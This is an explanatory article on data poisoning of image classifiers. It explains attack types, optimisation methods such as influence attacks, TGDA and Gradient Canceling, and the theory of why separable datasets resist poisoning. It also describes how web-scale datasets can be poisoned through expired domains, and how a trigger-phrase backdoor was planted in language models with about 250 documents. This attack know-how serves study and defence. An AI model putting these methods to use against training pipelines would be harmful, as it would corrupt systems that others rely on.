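# Data poisoning of image classifiers and the effect of representation quality

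## What are data poisoning and learned representations?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes errors it would not otherwise make. In *evasion*, by contrast, the attacker alters the input to a model that has already been trained. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors and language models, but image classifiers are the most studied case.

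A modern image classifier first computes a list of numbers from an image, called its *representation* or *features*, and then classifies the image using those numbers instead of the raw pixels. Some networks compute much better features than others. A classifier with better features may be less harmed by bad training data, depending on what the attacker wants and which parts of the network learn from the poisoned data.

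### The extractor and the head

An image classifier has two parts. The *feature extractor*, written f, is every layer except the last. It takes an image x and returns a vector f(x), which is the representation. In InceptionV3, an image network that many poisoning experiments use, this vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer is the *linear head*. It holds one weight vector w and one constant b for each class k, and computes a score

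$$s_k(x) = w_k^\top f(x) + b_k .$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the head defines a flat boundary through feature space, with one class on each side. Because this boundary cannot bend around individual images, the extractor has to map dogs to one region and fish to another.

Engineers train such a classifier in one of three ways, which *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) treats as separate test conditions for attacks. Training a head on a *frozen extractor* requires the least computation. The engineer takes a network already trained on a large collection (a *pretrained* network), keeps its weights fixed, and fits only the head to the new task. Poisoned images can then shift the boundary, but they cannot change where the extractor places any image. In *fine-tuning*, the engineer starts from the same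 pretrained weights but continues training some or all of the extractor on the new data. Training *from scratch* starts from random weights, so the network learns all its features from the new data, including any poisoned images.

Terminology varies between papers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, use "fine-tuning" to mean training only a head, on the same images used for pretraining. This blurs the important distinction between poison that can alter the features and poison that cannot.

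### Four kinds of attack

An *indiscriminate* attack raises the error on test data as a whole, regardless of which examples are misclassified. NIST calls it availability poisoning, because a bad enough model is no longer usable. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked a linear classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 9s. Inserting poisoned examples equal in number to 3% of the clean ones raised its test error from 4.3% to 10.9%.

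A *targeted* attack is meant to change the prediction for only one chosen test image. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a head on a frozen InceptionV3 to separate dogs from fish. To make it misclassify a particular photo of a fish, they imperceptibly changed the pixels of a dog photo until InceptionV3 gave it nearly the same features as the fish. They kept the label "dog", which a person checking the image would find correct, so this is also a *clean-label* attack. After training with this one extra image, the head classified the fish as a dog. They repeated the attack for 1,099 different target images, some of dogs and some of fish, and it worked every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up, since the head had 2,048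 weights and only 1,801 training images and could fit them all exactly.

In a *backdoor* attack, the model learns to misclassify any image that carries a chosen mark, the *trigger*. *BadNets* (2017) describes a traffic-sign detector whose training data included stop signs with a small sticker-like square and the label "speed limit". The trained model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed close to normal. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A backdoor attacker has to alter both the training data and, later, the image to be misclassified.

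Data poisoning can also be defensive. *Unlearnable examples* are often made by people who want to keep their own photos out of other people's models. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add faint noise to each image, computed so that a network can reach a very low training error from the noise without learning much about what the picture shows. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, normally reaches about 95% accuracy there, but fell to 20% when trained only on altered images. The effect depends heavily on the share of images altered. With 80% altered and 20% clean, accuracy was 87%, slightly above the 84% reached by training on the clean images alone. The noise can still work for a single class if all of that class's training images are altered. In a face-recognition test with more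 than 10,000 people, 50 had noise added to their training photos. The model recognised 16% of clean photos of those 50 people, compared with 86% for ordinary participants.

The attacker's powers differ between these cases about as much as the aims do. The table gives what studies typically assume.

| Attack | Number of examples | Labels | Pixel changes | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
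| Indiscriminate | A small share, often 3% | Usually the attacker's choice | Any valid image, unless the study demands natural-looking ones | Full: data, model and training procedure |
| Targeted | From one image to about 1% of the set | Must look right to a person | Small, often at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale | Usually the architecture and training method, plus the weights of a frozen extractor |
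| Backdoor | A share of the set; 10% was enough in a digit test in *BadNets* | The attacker's class; clean-label versions keep the true one | A trigger, often a visible patch | Little for a plain patch, though the *BadNets* attacker ran the training |
| Unlearnable examples | All images, or all of one class | Unchanged | At most 8 steps out of 255 | None of the victim's network; noise computed on one network works on others |

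Security researchers call an attacker *white-box* if they know the model fully, *black-box* if they know nothing about its internal workings, and *grey-box* if they know something in between. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume a white-box attacker. This favors the attacker, but they argue that a defender should measure the strongest threat. They also point out that attacks prepared on a substitute model lose much of their effectiveness.

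There is also some reason to doubt the pixel limits. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created several published "clean-label" attacks, some of the poisoned images were visibly damaged, including an unrecognisable image of a cat. When they applied the same limit to all attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255, every attack they tested became less effective.

### Budget, constraint set and error increase

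Two limits define what an attacker who inserts examples may do. The *poisoning budget* ε caps the number of inserted examples as a fraction of the clean ones. The *constraint set* C contains every example the attacker is allowed to insert. If S_c is the clean training set and S_p the poisoned addition, Suya and colleagues write the two limits as

$$|S_p| \le \varepsilon\,|S_c| \quad\text{and}\quad S_p \subseteq C .$$

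If a data set has 10,000 clean images, half trucks and half ships, a budget of ε = 3% lets the attacker add 300 poisoned images. The engineer, who cannot tell the poisoned images from the clean ones, then trains on 10,300 images, of which 2.9% are poisoned. Xu and colleagues instead have the attacker replace images, and they divide by the size of the whole training set, so 3% would mean 300 poisoned images and 9,700 clean ones. The two conventions nearly agree at small budgets. They differ most for unlearnable examples, where every training image is poisoned. Dividing by the whole training set then gives 100%, but dividing by the number of clean images means dividing by zero, so Lu and colleagues write this case as ε = ∞.

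The budget sets how many images the attacker inserts, and the constraint set C determines which images are allowed. C might contain every image with valid pixel values, under either label, or only images that pass for real photographs. It can shrink further if the engineer discards outliers before training. A damage figure reported with a budget but no constraint set means very little. With a 3% budget and no requirement that the images look natural, Lu and colleagues' attack cut the accuracy of a head on a frozen extractor by 29.5 points on CIFAR-10, using images that resembled nothing recognizable. When they required the images to stay close to real photos, the same attack at the same budget cut accuracy by 2.5 points.

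*Error increase* is test error after poisoning minus test error without it, in percentage points. Suppose the truck-and-ship classifier gets 40 of 2,000 test images wrong after clean training (2%) and 180 wrong after training with the 300 extra images (9%). The error increase is 7 points. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective when the error increase exceeds the budget, so this attack, with a budget of 3%, is effective. They also concede that the ratio of the two errors, 4.5 in this example, might matter more where security is critical.

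A percentage also doesn't show how many images are poisoned. A 3% budget allows 300 poisoned images in a data set of 10,000, but 30,000 in a data set of a million. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on the size of the data set, so comparing two experiments by percentage alone can mislead.

### What counts as a good representation

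Researchers usually test an extractor by freezing it, training a linear head on clean labelled images and measuring the head's accuracy on clean test images. Since the head can only draw flat boundaries, high accuracy means the extractor has already separated the classes.

Accuracy does not show how far apart the classes are. Two extractors might both give 99% accuracy even if the classes are far apart in one and almost touching in the other. A second kind of measure therefore uses the distances directly. The *separability ratio* (Sep/SD) is the distance between the class averages along the head's weight vector, divided by the spread within the classes along the same vector. Sep/Size instead divides that distance by the width of the constraint set, which limits where the attacker can place poisoned points.

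All of these describe where the extractor puts ordinary images. They do not measure how far f(x) moves when someone changes x slightly, because a clean test set contains no such changes. An extractor can place ordinary images very well and still be very sensitive to small changes. The dog-and-fish classifier had a clean accuracy of 99.5%, yet the attack succeeded every time when Shafahi and colleagues allowed no pixel to change by more than 2 steps out of 255. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), a newer network, a ConvNeXt model, correctly classified 99.57% of ordinary images from ten ImageNet classes but only 8.45% of images altered by projected gradient descent, a standard method of computing pixel changes that raise a network's error. Random guessing would give 10%. That experiment measured evasion, since it altered the images the model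 had to classify, but clean-label poisoning uses the same weakness.

### Poisoning data from the web

Data poisoning matters in practice largely because attackers can cheaply get their images into large training sets collected from the web. LAION-400M, a data set of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone who buys it can serve a different image from the old address, and later users will download that image instead.

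In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of the data set, replacing images but not captions, because someone who buys a domain cannot edit the captions. When they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the data set, the trained model assigned a chosen image to the attacker's class 60% of the time.

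They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. The closest match was a domain squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Six of the ten data sets they examined have since adopted integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original, though these checks also reject harmless changes like resizing. NIST lists real poisoning incidents, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and mass attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, but none of them involved an image classifier. Concern about image classifiers is therefore based more on evidence that attackers could poison them than on known harm.

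Newer evidence suggests that poisoning does not get harder as data sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) also holds that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, and still rates web-scale poisoning as practical.

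These were text models, and the attack was a backdoor. A trigger phrase rarely appears in clean data, so adding clean text does little to weaken the association the model learns from the poisoned examples. An indiscriminate attack on an image classifier has to counteract the effect of the clean images directly, so there is no good reason to assume a constant number of poisoned images would suffice.

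### Two questions about better features

Whether better features protect against poisoning is two questions. One is whether a clean, better extractor protects a head that learns from poisoned data, as when someone downloads a trustworthy pretrained network and fits a head to images gathered from the web. Because the features are fixed before the attacker acts, one can measure their quality first and then measure the damage from the poison.

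The other question is whether a better network is more resistant to poisoning when all its layers are trained on poisoned data, through fine-tuning or from scratch. Feature quality then depends partly on the attack, so a good score after clean training may not apply to the network that poisoned training produces. The attack can also work differently. When Shafahi and colleagues trained only the head, a single poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. When they trained every layer, the boundary hardly moved even with 50 poisoned images, because training adjusted the early layers and changed the features instead.

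## How does a small share of bad training data raise a classifier's error?

An indiscriminate attacker controls a few percent of the training examples and nothing else. The poisoned images never appear in the test set, so they can raise the error only by changing the trained weights. The attacker therefore has to predict how data the victim has not yet seen will affect training.

### The nested problem

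Let θ stand for all the weights the victim trains, and L(S; θ) for the total *loss* on a data set S. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is large when the model is confidently wrong. With clean data S_c and poisoned data S_p, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{S_p}\; L\big(V;\,\theta^*(S_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(S_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L(S_c\cup S_p;\,\theta),$$

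subject to the budget ε and the constraint set C.

V is a set of clean images that the attacker holds back to stand in for the test set, which is usually secret. The victim's training is an optimisation problem nested inside the attacker's. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat this nested problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first and a follower (the victim) makes the best reply.

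S_p affects the loss on V only through the trained weights. If the attacker changes one pixel of a poisoned image and holds the weights fixed, the loss on V doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and ordinary gradient ascent doesn't work. The attacker has to know how the trained weights would change, which in principle means retraining the model after every edit. That is feasible for a linear classifier with a standard loss, which trains quickly and has essentially one best set of weights. A deep network takes much longer to train and can end up with many different sets of weights.

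### One mislabelled point, worked by hand

A very small linear classifier shows how bad data does its damage. Suppose a single number x describes each image, and the label y is +1 for a truck and −1 for a ship. The classifier predicts "truck" when wx + b is positive, so its boundary lies at x = −b/w. It trains on the *hinge loss*,

$$\ell = \max\{0,\; 1 - y(wx+b)\},$$

which is zero once a point is on the correct side with a score of at least 1, and otherwise grows in a straight line. Suya and colleagues use the same loss with a penalty on large weights. In this example the penalty is tiny and only breaks ties.

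The clean data are three ships at x = −1 and three trucks at x = 1, 2 and 4. Training gives w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at x = 0 with no loss and no errors. The attacker adds one point at x = 8 labeled "ship". The table compares three settings of the weights. The real ships have zero loss in all of them.

| Weights | Boundary | Loss on the trucks | Loss on the poisoned point | Total |
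|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, b = 0 (the clean solution) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| w = 0.4, b = −0.6 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| w = 0, b = −1 | None: everything is a ship | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The middle row is the best possible setting, so training ends there. The boundary has moved from 0 to 1.5, so the truck at x = 1 is now on the wrong side. The model still classifies the poisoned point as a truck, but this doesn't matter to the attacker, who only needed training to adjust the model toward a lower loss on that point.

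The poisoned point has to be far out because its effect on w grows with its distance from zero. For any point with a positive loss, the gradient is −yx with respect to w and −y with respect to b. All such points have equally large gradients for b, but a point at x = 8 has a gradient for w eight times as large as a point at x = 1. Points with zero loss have zero gradient. At the clean solution, the six clean points all have zero loss, so they don't counteract the poisoned point, and w falls until enough trucks have a positive loss to balance it.

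If the attacker puts the same point at x = 3, the boundary moves only to 0.5 and the classifier makes no errors. At x = 20, w falls to zero and the model classifies every truck as a ship. Two points at x = 3 have the same effect as one at x = 8, so an attacker who can't place a point far away can add more points instead. The constraint set therefore matters as much as the budget. One point in six is a budget of 17%, far more than the usual 3%, but real images have thousands of dimensions in which a poisoned image can be extreme.

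### Following the gradient through training

The most direct attacks calculate how the trained weights respond to a change in a poisoned example z. At the end of training the gradient of the training loss is zero. If z changes slightly, the weights must move so that the gradient is zero again, and calculus (the implicit function theorem) gives the size of that movement. The effect on the held-out loss is

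$$\frac{dL(V;\theta^*)}{dz} = -\,\nabla_\theta L(V;\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_z\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta^*) .$$

The last factor is how much the change in z alters that example's push on the weights. The inverse of H, the *Hessian* (the table of second derivatives of the training loss), converts the push into a movement of the weights. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on V.

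An *influence attack* applies this formula repeatedly. The attacker trains the model on clean and poisoned data, computes the derivative for each poisoned example, and moves the example in the direction that raises the loss on V. The attacker then moves any example that has left the constraint set back into it and trains the model again.

For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so nobody inverts it directly. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, describe the inverse as the main bottleneck of this approach. The formula also assumes that H is invertible and that training has reached an exact minimum, but engineers usually stop training earlier. Some methods therefore replace H with the identity matrix, which takes little computation but discards all information about the loss's curvature. Others, including the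 *back-gradient attack*, differentiate through the last few training steps, which is known as *unrolling*. This takes a lot of memory, and unrolling only a few steps gives a biased answer.

*Total gradient descent ascent* (TGDA), the attack that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps H in the calculation but never forms the full matrix. It finds the product of H⁻¹ and the loss gradient by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with a vector. It then alternates between attacker steps, which move the poisoned data up the full derivative above, and victim steps, which move the weights down the ordinary training gradient. By default, the victim takes 20 steps for each attacker step.

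Earlier attacks mostly built poisoned images one at a time. TGDA uses a second, small network that takes a clean image and its label and returns an altered image, leaving the label unchanged. The attacker adjusts this network's weights instead of individual pixels, so the running time does not grow with the number of poisoned images. Before the attack, the network learns to reproduce its input. The poisoned digits used against neural networks looked very similar to clean ones. When Lu and colleagues skipped the initial training, the images looked wrong and did less damage.

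### Replacing the attacker's goal

The *min-max attack* avoids the nested derivative by giving the attacker an easier goal, to maximise the same training loss that the victim minimises:

$$\max_{S_p}\,\min_{\theta}\; L(S_c\cup S_p;\,\theta).$$

The poisoned points now appear directly in the attacker's objective, so the attacker can repeatedly find the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, add it and update the model. This works well against linear models, because a linear boundary cannot shift to fit an extreme mislabelled point without also shifting elsewhere.

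But a high training loss does not always mean a high test loss. The attacker's total includes the loss on the poisoned points, so the attack can raise it by adding points that are hard to fit. When Lu and colleagues tried this attack on a small *convolutional network* (CNN), a network that scans an image with small filters, test accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. An improved version also requires the poisoned points to have a low loss under a chosen bad model, which steers training towards that model. This version lowered the same network's accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

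### Choosing the bad weights first

In *model-targeted attacks*, the attacker first picks weights θ_bad that classify badly, then looks for data that would make training end at those weights. Because θ_bad is fixed, the second step needs no retraining.

Early versions of the attack usually got their bad weights by training on data with many flipped labels. This works on linear models but has little effect on neural networks. When Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labelled images as there were clean ones, their two small networks lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy.

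Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead took a cleanly trained network and changed its weights directly, in the direction that raised its loss, within a limit on the total change. Nobody could do this to a victim's model, but it produces a target. Their attack, *Gradient Canceling* (GC), then searches for poisoned data that satisfies

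$$\sum_{z\in S_c}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta_{bad}) \;+\; \sum_{z\in S_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta_{bad}) \;=\; 0 .$$

If the clean and poisoned gradients cancel at θ_bad, gradient descent does not move away from it, just as the trucks' pushes cancelled the poisoned point's push in the worked example. The attacker computes the sum of the clean gradients at θ_bad once, then takes a random sample of correctly labelled clean images and adjusts their pixels by gradient descent until the clean and poisoned gradients add up to as close to zero as possible.

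The condition means that training would stay at θ_bad once it got there, but the attack could still fail because a victim who starts from random weights might never reach that point. Lu and colleagues therefore evaluated the attack by retraining each network from scratch on the combined data.

They also proved that some weights are out of reach at a small budget. In two-class logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, bad weights make many confident mistakes, and the clean data push strongly to shrink them. The poisoned data have to push back towards larger weights. A single poisoned point can contribute at most about 0.28 to that push, measured along θ_bad, however far out it lies. Reaching θ_bad therefore requires a budget of at least

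$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\theta_{bad}^\top\, \bar g}{0.28},\; 0\right\},$$

where ḡ is the average gradient of the clean data at θ_bad. Distance alone cannot get an attacker past this limit.

The limit depends on how confident the bad model's predictions are. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves every prediction the same, but the clean data then pulls training away from those weights less strongly. In a three-point example from Lu and colleagues, clean training produces one set of weights without any poison. Reaching double those weights takes a poison budget of 67%, even though the predictions are the same. The same effect appeared on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. At a budget of 3%, halving the target weights raised GC's damage to logistic regression from 23 points to 44, and to a CNN from 9.6 points to 12.

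### Measured damage to networks trained from scratch

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at a budget of 3%. A minus sign means that accuracy rose. All the measurements are by Lu and colleagues, and those in the last column come from their GC experiments. ResNet-18 is a much deeper network than the others.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | Min-max | Back-gradient | TGDA | GC |
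|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | −0.42 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | Not tested | Not tested | 5.54 | 13.73 |

The best attack in 2022 lowered every model's accuracy on MNIST by less than 3 points, so none of those attacks was effective by the test of whether the damage exceeds the budget. A year later, GC cut the CNN's accuracy from 99.1% to 89.6% and ResNet-18's from about 95% to 81%. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, ResNet-18 lost 18.3 points, not much more than it lost at 3%. One reason is that the target weights lower accuracy by only 21.7 points, which roughly caps what an attack aimed at them can do.

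Computing time also limited the older methods. The back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours against the CNN, while TGDA took 75. The back-gradient attack had looked strong in its original tests, which used 1,000 training images, but Lu and colleagues found that it weakened as the training set grew with the budget fixed at 3%.

The GC results partly depend on images that no camera or file format would produce, because the attack could give pixels values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean data, the damage to the CNN fell from 9.55 points to 5.87, and the damage to the three-layer network fell to 3.25. That is still several times TGDA's result.

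Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues developed a stronger attack in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). They returned to the direct approach and computed the exact gradient through an entire training run. Standard software would have to store every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Their method saves the state of training at a few points and reruns the stretches between them to recover the other results. Ordinary training also responds so erratically to small changes in the data that the gradients were often infinite, so they made training smoother, for example by rearranging some layers and shrinking the network's final outputs.

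They then let the attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), using only valid pixel values. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. GC lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point under the same conditions. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference from GC's published result to the pixel limit. But clipping removed only about two fifths of GC's effect on the MNIST CNN, so differences in the training set-up may also have contributed.

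A real attacker cannot make the victim adopt smoother training. When Engstrom and colleagues used the same poisoned images in an ordinary training run, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This is the best evidence so far that a small share of valid images can seriously harm a network trained from scratch. The test used one data set and only 12 passes through the data, and the attacker could alter labels as well as pixels.

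Replacing images instead of adding them probably explains little of the improvement. Lu and colleagues tested both options for GC, and the damage to the CNN was 9.62 points with replacement and 9.55 without. The gain more likely comes from a better gradient, and methods for computing such gradients are still improving. Liao and colleagues approximate the Hessian one layer at a time, so applying its inverse takes little computation. Across a range of nested problems, their method gave better results for the computing time than conjugate gradients, which TGDA uses.

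### Real resistance or weak attacks?

Networks have some resistance to crude poisoning. A linear classifier has one flat boundary, so fitting a bad point moves the boundary everywhere. A network can bend its boundary around a mislabelled image without changing its other predictions. This probably explains why flipped labels barely affect the networks in the table, though they raise logistic regression's error by 1.5 points.

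It's much less clear that networks resist *carefully optimised* poison. Damage to the same CNN at the same budget rose from 0.09 points with the back-gradient attack to 1.11 with TGDA and 9.55 with GC. On CIFAR-10, with poison limited to valid pixel values, the damage rose from under 1 point with GC to about 14 with the exact gradient. The networks had not become weaker, so the early damage was small mostly because the attacks were poor.

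Suya and colleagues ran influence, min-max and two model-targeted attacks on linear classifiers. Unlike attacks on neural networks, these usually did about the same damage as each other on any given data set, although the damage varied greatly between data sets. The similar results from such different methods suggest, but don't prove, that the attacks did close to the most damage possible.

Lu and colleagues' reachability limit is the best argument for a real barrier. They estimate that reaching the target weights in their main experiments would take a poisoning budget of 98% for the CNN and 129% for ResNet-18. The limit they proved for ten classes is about four times smaller, still far above 3%. But this rules out only particular weights, and an attacker can look for other harmful weights with a lower limit. GC also did 9.55 points of damage to the CNN with far less than the required budget.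 The limit is therefore weak evidence about the most damage possible at 3%.

Comparing a linear model on one data set with a network on another doesn't show which is more robust either. TGDA did twice as much damage to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as to logistic regression on MNIST, but on MNIST the linear model lost more than the CNN under every attack in the table. With clipped GC images, it lost 11.3 points and the CNN lost 5.9. Some of the network's advantage therefore remains under a stronger attack, but the experiments described here don't include the exact-gradient attack on both kinds of model under the same limits.

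These figures are also all for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training procedure. When Lu and colleagues prepared TGDA images against logistic regression and used them on the CNN, accuracy fell by 0.27 points instead of 1.11. Images prepared against the CNN worked well on the other models, and did slightly more damage to logistic regression than images prepared against logistic regression itself. An attacker who has to guess the victim's model may therefore do better by preparing the images against a more complex one.

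## Why are some image datasets hard to poison even without a defence?

The same attacks at the same budget do very different amounts of damage to different data sets. Suya and colleagues attacked an undefended linear *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights, using a 3% poisoning budget. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST 1–7), the best of four attacks raised the error by only 2.4 percentage points. The best attack added 2.7 points on 6s and 9s, and 6.6 on 4s and 9s. It added 7.9 points on Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) and 31.9 on Enron (spam and ordinary emails).

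Either the 1s and 7s resist every possible attack, or nobody has yet found a good attack on them. Trying more attacks cannot settle this, and computing the best attack exactly is usually impractical. Even the narrower problem of altering one prediction by changing only labels is hard. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the fewest label changes needed is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every data set. Suya and colleagues therefore worked out the best attack for a very simple kind of data, then checked whether the properties that mattered there also explain the results on real data.

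### Separability, spread and room for poison

Let w be the weight vector of the classifier trained on clean data. The number wᵀx gives the position of an example x along that vector, and the classifier's decision depends only on this position. Three quantities describe a task along w:

$$\mathrm{Sep}_w=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[w^\top x\mid y=-1]-\mathbb{E}[w^\top x\mid y=+1]\,\big|$$

$$\mathrm{SD}_w=\sqrt{p_-\,\mathrm{Var}[w^\top x\mid y=-1]+p_+\,\mathrm{Var}[w^\top x\mid y=+1]}$$

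$$\mathrm{Size}_w(C)=\max_{(x,y)\in C} w^\top x-\min_{(x,y)\in C} w^\top x$$

These are the *projected separability* (Sep), *standard deviation* (SD) and *constraint size* (Size), where p₋ and p₊ are the shares of examples in each class. Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size because doubling all the weights doubles all three quantities but changes neither the ratios nor any prediction. A task should be hard to poison when both ratios are high.

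Size can be surprisingly large when there are many inputs. Suppose the only rule is that each pixel or feature i must lie between a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ. The width is then

$$\mathrm{Size}_w(C)=\sum_i |w_i|\,(h_i-l_i),$$

because the attacker can set every input to its most harmful extreme at the same time. Ordinary images never do this, so the room for poison can be many times wider than the region the clean data occupy.

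### The best attack in one dimension

In the simple case, each example is a single number x. The two classes are equally common, and each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred at γ₁ for label −1 and at γ₂ for label +1. The attacker can put a point anywhere between −u and u, with either label. The classifier predicts the sign of wx + b, where b can be any number but w can only be 1 or −1. Training can therefore move the boundary or swap the two sides, but it cannot shrink the weight. Sep is γ₂ − γ₁, SD is σ and Size is 2u.

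Suya and colleagues proved that the best attack needs poison at no more than two places, x = −u with label +1 and x = u with label −1. When w = 1, a poisoned point that has any loss contributes the same amount to the gradient for b wherever it lies. The attacker can therefore move it to one end of the range without reducing its effect on b. Moving it there also raises its loss, which makes w = 1 a worse fit to the data. When w = −1, the same extreme points have no loss.

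If the poison makes w = 1 costly enough, training switches to w = −1 and the classifier gets most examples wrong. The error is then Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the attacker cannot achieve this flip, the best option is to put all the poison at one end and shift the boundary by some distance s. The error is then

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)+2s}{2\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)-2s}{2\sigma}\right).$$

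Take σ = 1, a budget of ε = 0.03 and class centres at −1 and 1. The clean boundary is at 0 and the clean error is 15.87%. To force a flip, the attacker puts half the poison at each end, so that the two pulls on b cancel. With w = 1, the average clean loss is 0.399 and each poisoned point has a loss of 1 + u. With w = −1, the clean loss is 2.008 and the poison has no loss. Training therefore flips the weight once

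$$0.399+0.03\,(1+u)\;\ge\;2.008,$$

which requires u to be about 53. Nearly all the clean data lie between −4 and 4, so the attacker would need values more than ten times as extreme as any normal example.

With a smaller u, the attacker can only shift the boundary. The poisoned points all pull it in one direction with a total force of 0.03, and the clean points near it pull in the opposite direction. The forces balance when Φ(s) = 0.53, which gives a shift of only 0.075 and raises the error to 15.93%.

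The table repeats the calculation with the classes further apart.

| Class centres | Sep/SD | u needed for a flip | Shift without a flip | Clean error | Poisoned error without a flip | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 53 | 0.08 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 0.07 |
| −3 and 3 | 6 | 132 | 0.50 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.18 |
| −5 and 5 | 10 | 199 | 2.45 | Almost 0 | 0.27% | 0.27 |

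Moving the centres from ±1 to ±3 makes a flip much harder and cuts the poisoned error to a fiftieth, but the increase in error caused by the poison more than doubles. When the classes are far apart, few clean points are close enough to the boundary to counteract the poison, so the same poison moves the boundary more than six times as far. The final error stays low because the boundary crosses mostly empty space.

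Separability therefore helps keep the poisoned error low more reliably than it limits the increase in error. Suya and colleagues say that greater separation also makes it harder to raise the error by moving the boundary, but these figures show the opposite. However, all three increases are tiny compared with the 3% budget, so none would count as an effective attack.

The theorem leaves out an important kind of damage, which occurs when the weight shrinks during real training. In the truck-and-ship example, a single distant point reduced w from 1 to 0.4. A smaller weight brings the two classes' scores closer together, so a slight movement of the boundary causes more errors. When Suya and colleagues let w take any value in simulations, the error rose steadily with u once u was large enough, and it rose more for data with a lower Sep/SD. Real attacks probably do much of their damage this way,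 without flipping the weight.

The one-dimensional case is still a useful test of existing attacks. Suya and colleagues drew 10,000 training points from such bell curves and compared the best known attack with the theoretical optimum, after rescaling the poisoned weights to match the theorem. The attack did nearly as much damage as the optimum across a range of separability ratios. This is some evidence that the weak results on MNIST 1–7 are not just due to poor attacks, although an attack that is nearly optimal in one dimension may be further from optimal on images with 784 pixels.

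### An upper limit for any linear classifier

Nobody has an exact solution for real images, but there is an upper limit on the damage. If h_c is the classifier trained on clean data, with weights w_c, then after the best possible attack

$$\text{error}\;\le\; L(h_c)+\varepsilon\,\ell_M\big(\mathrm{Size}_{w_c}(C)\big).$$

L(h_c) is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data. For the hinge loss, ℓ_M(t) = max{0, 1 + t}, which is the loss of a misclassified point whose score has magnitude t.

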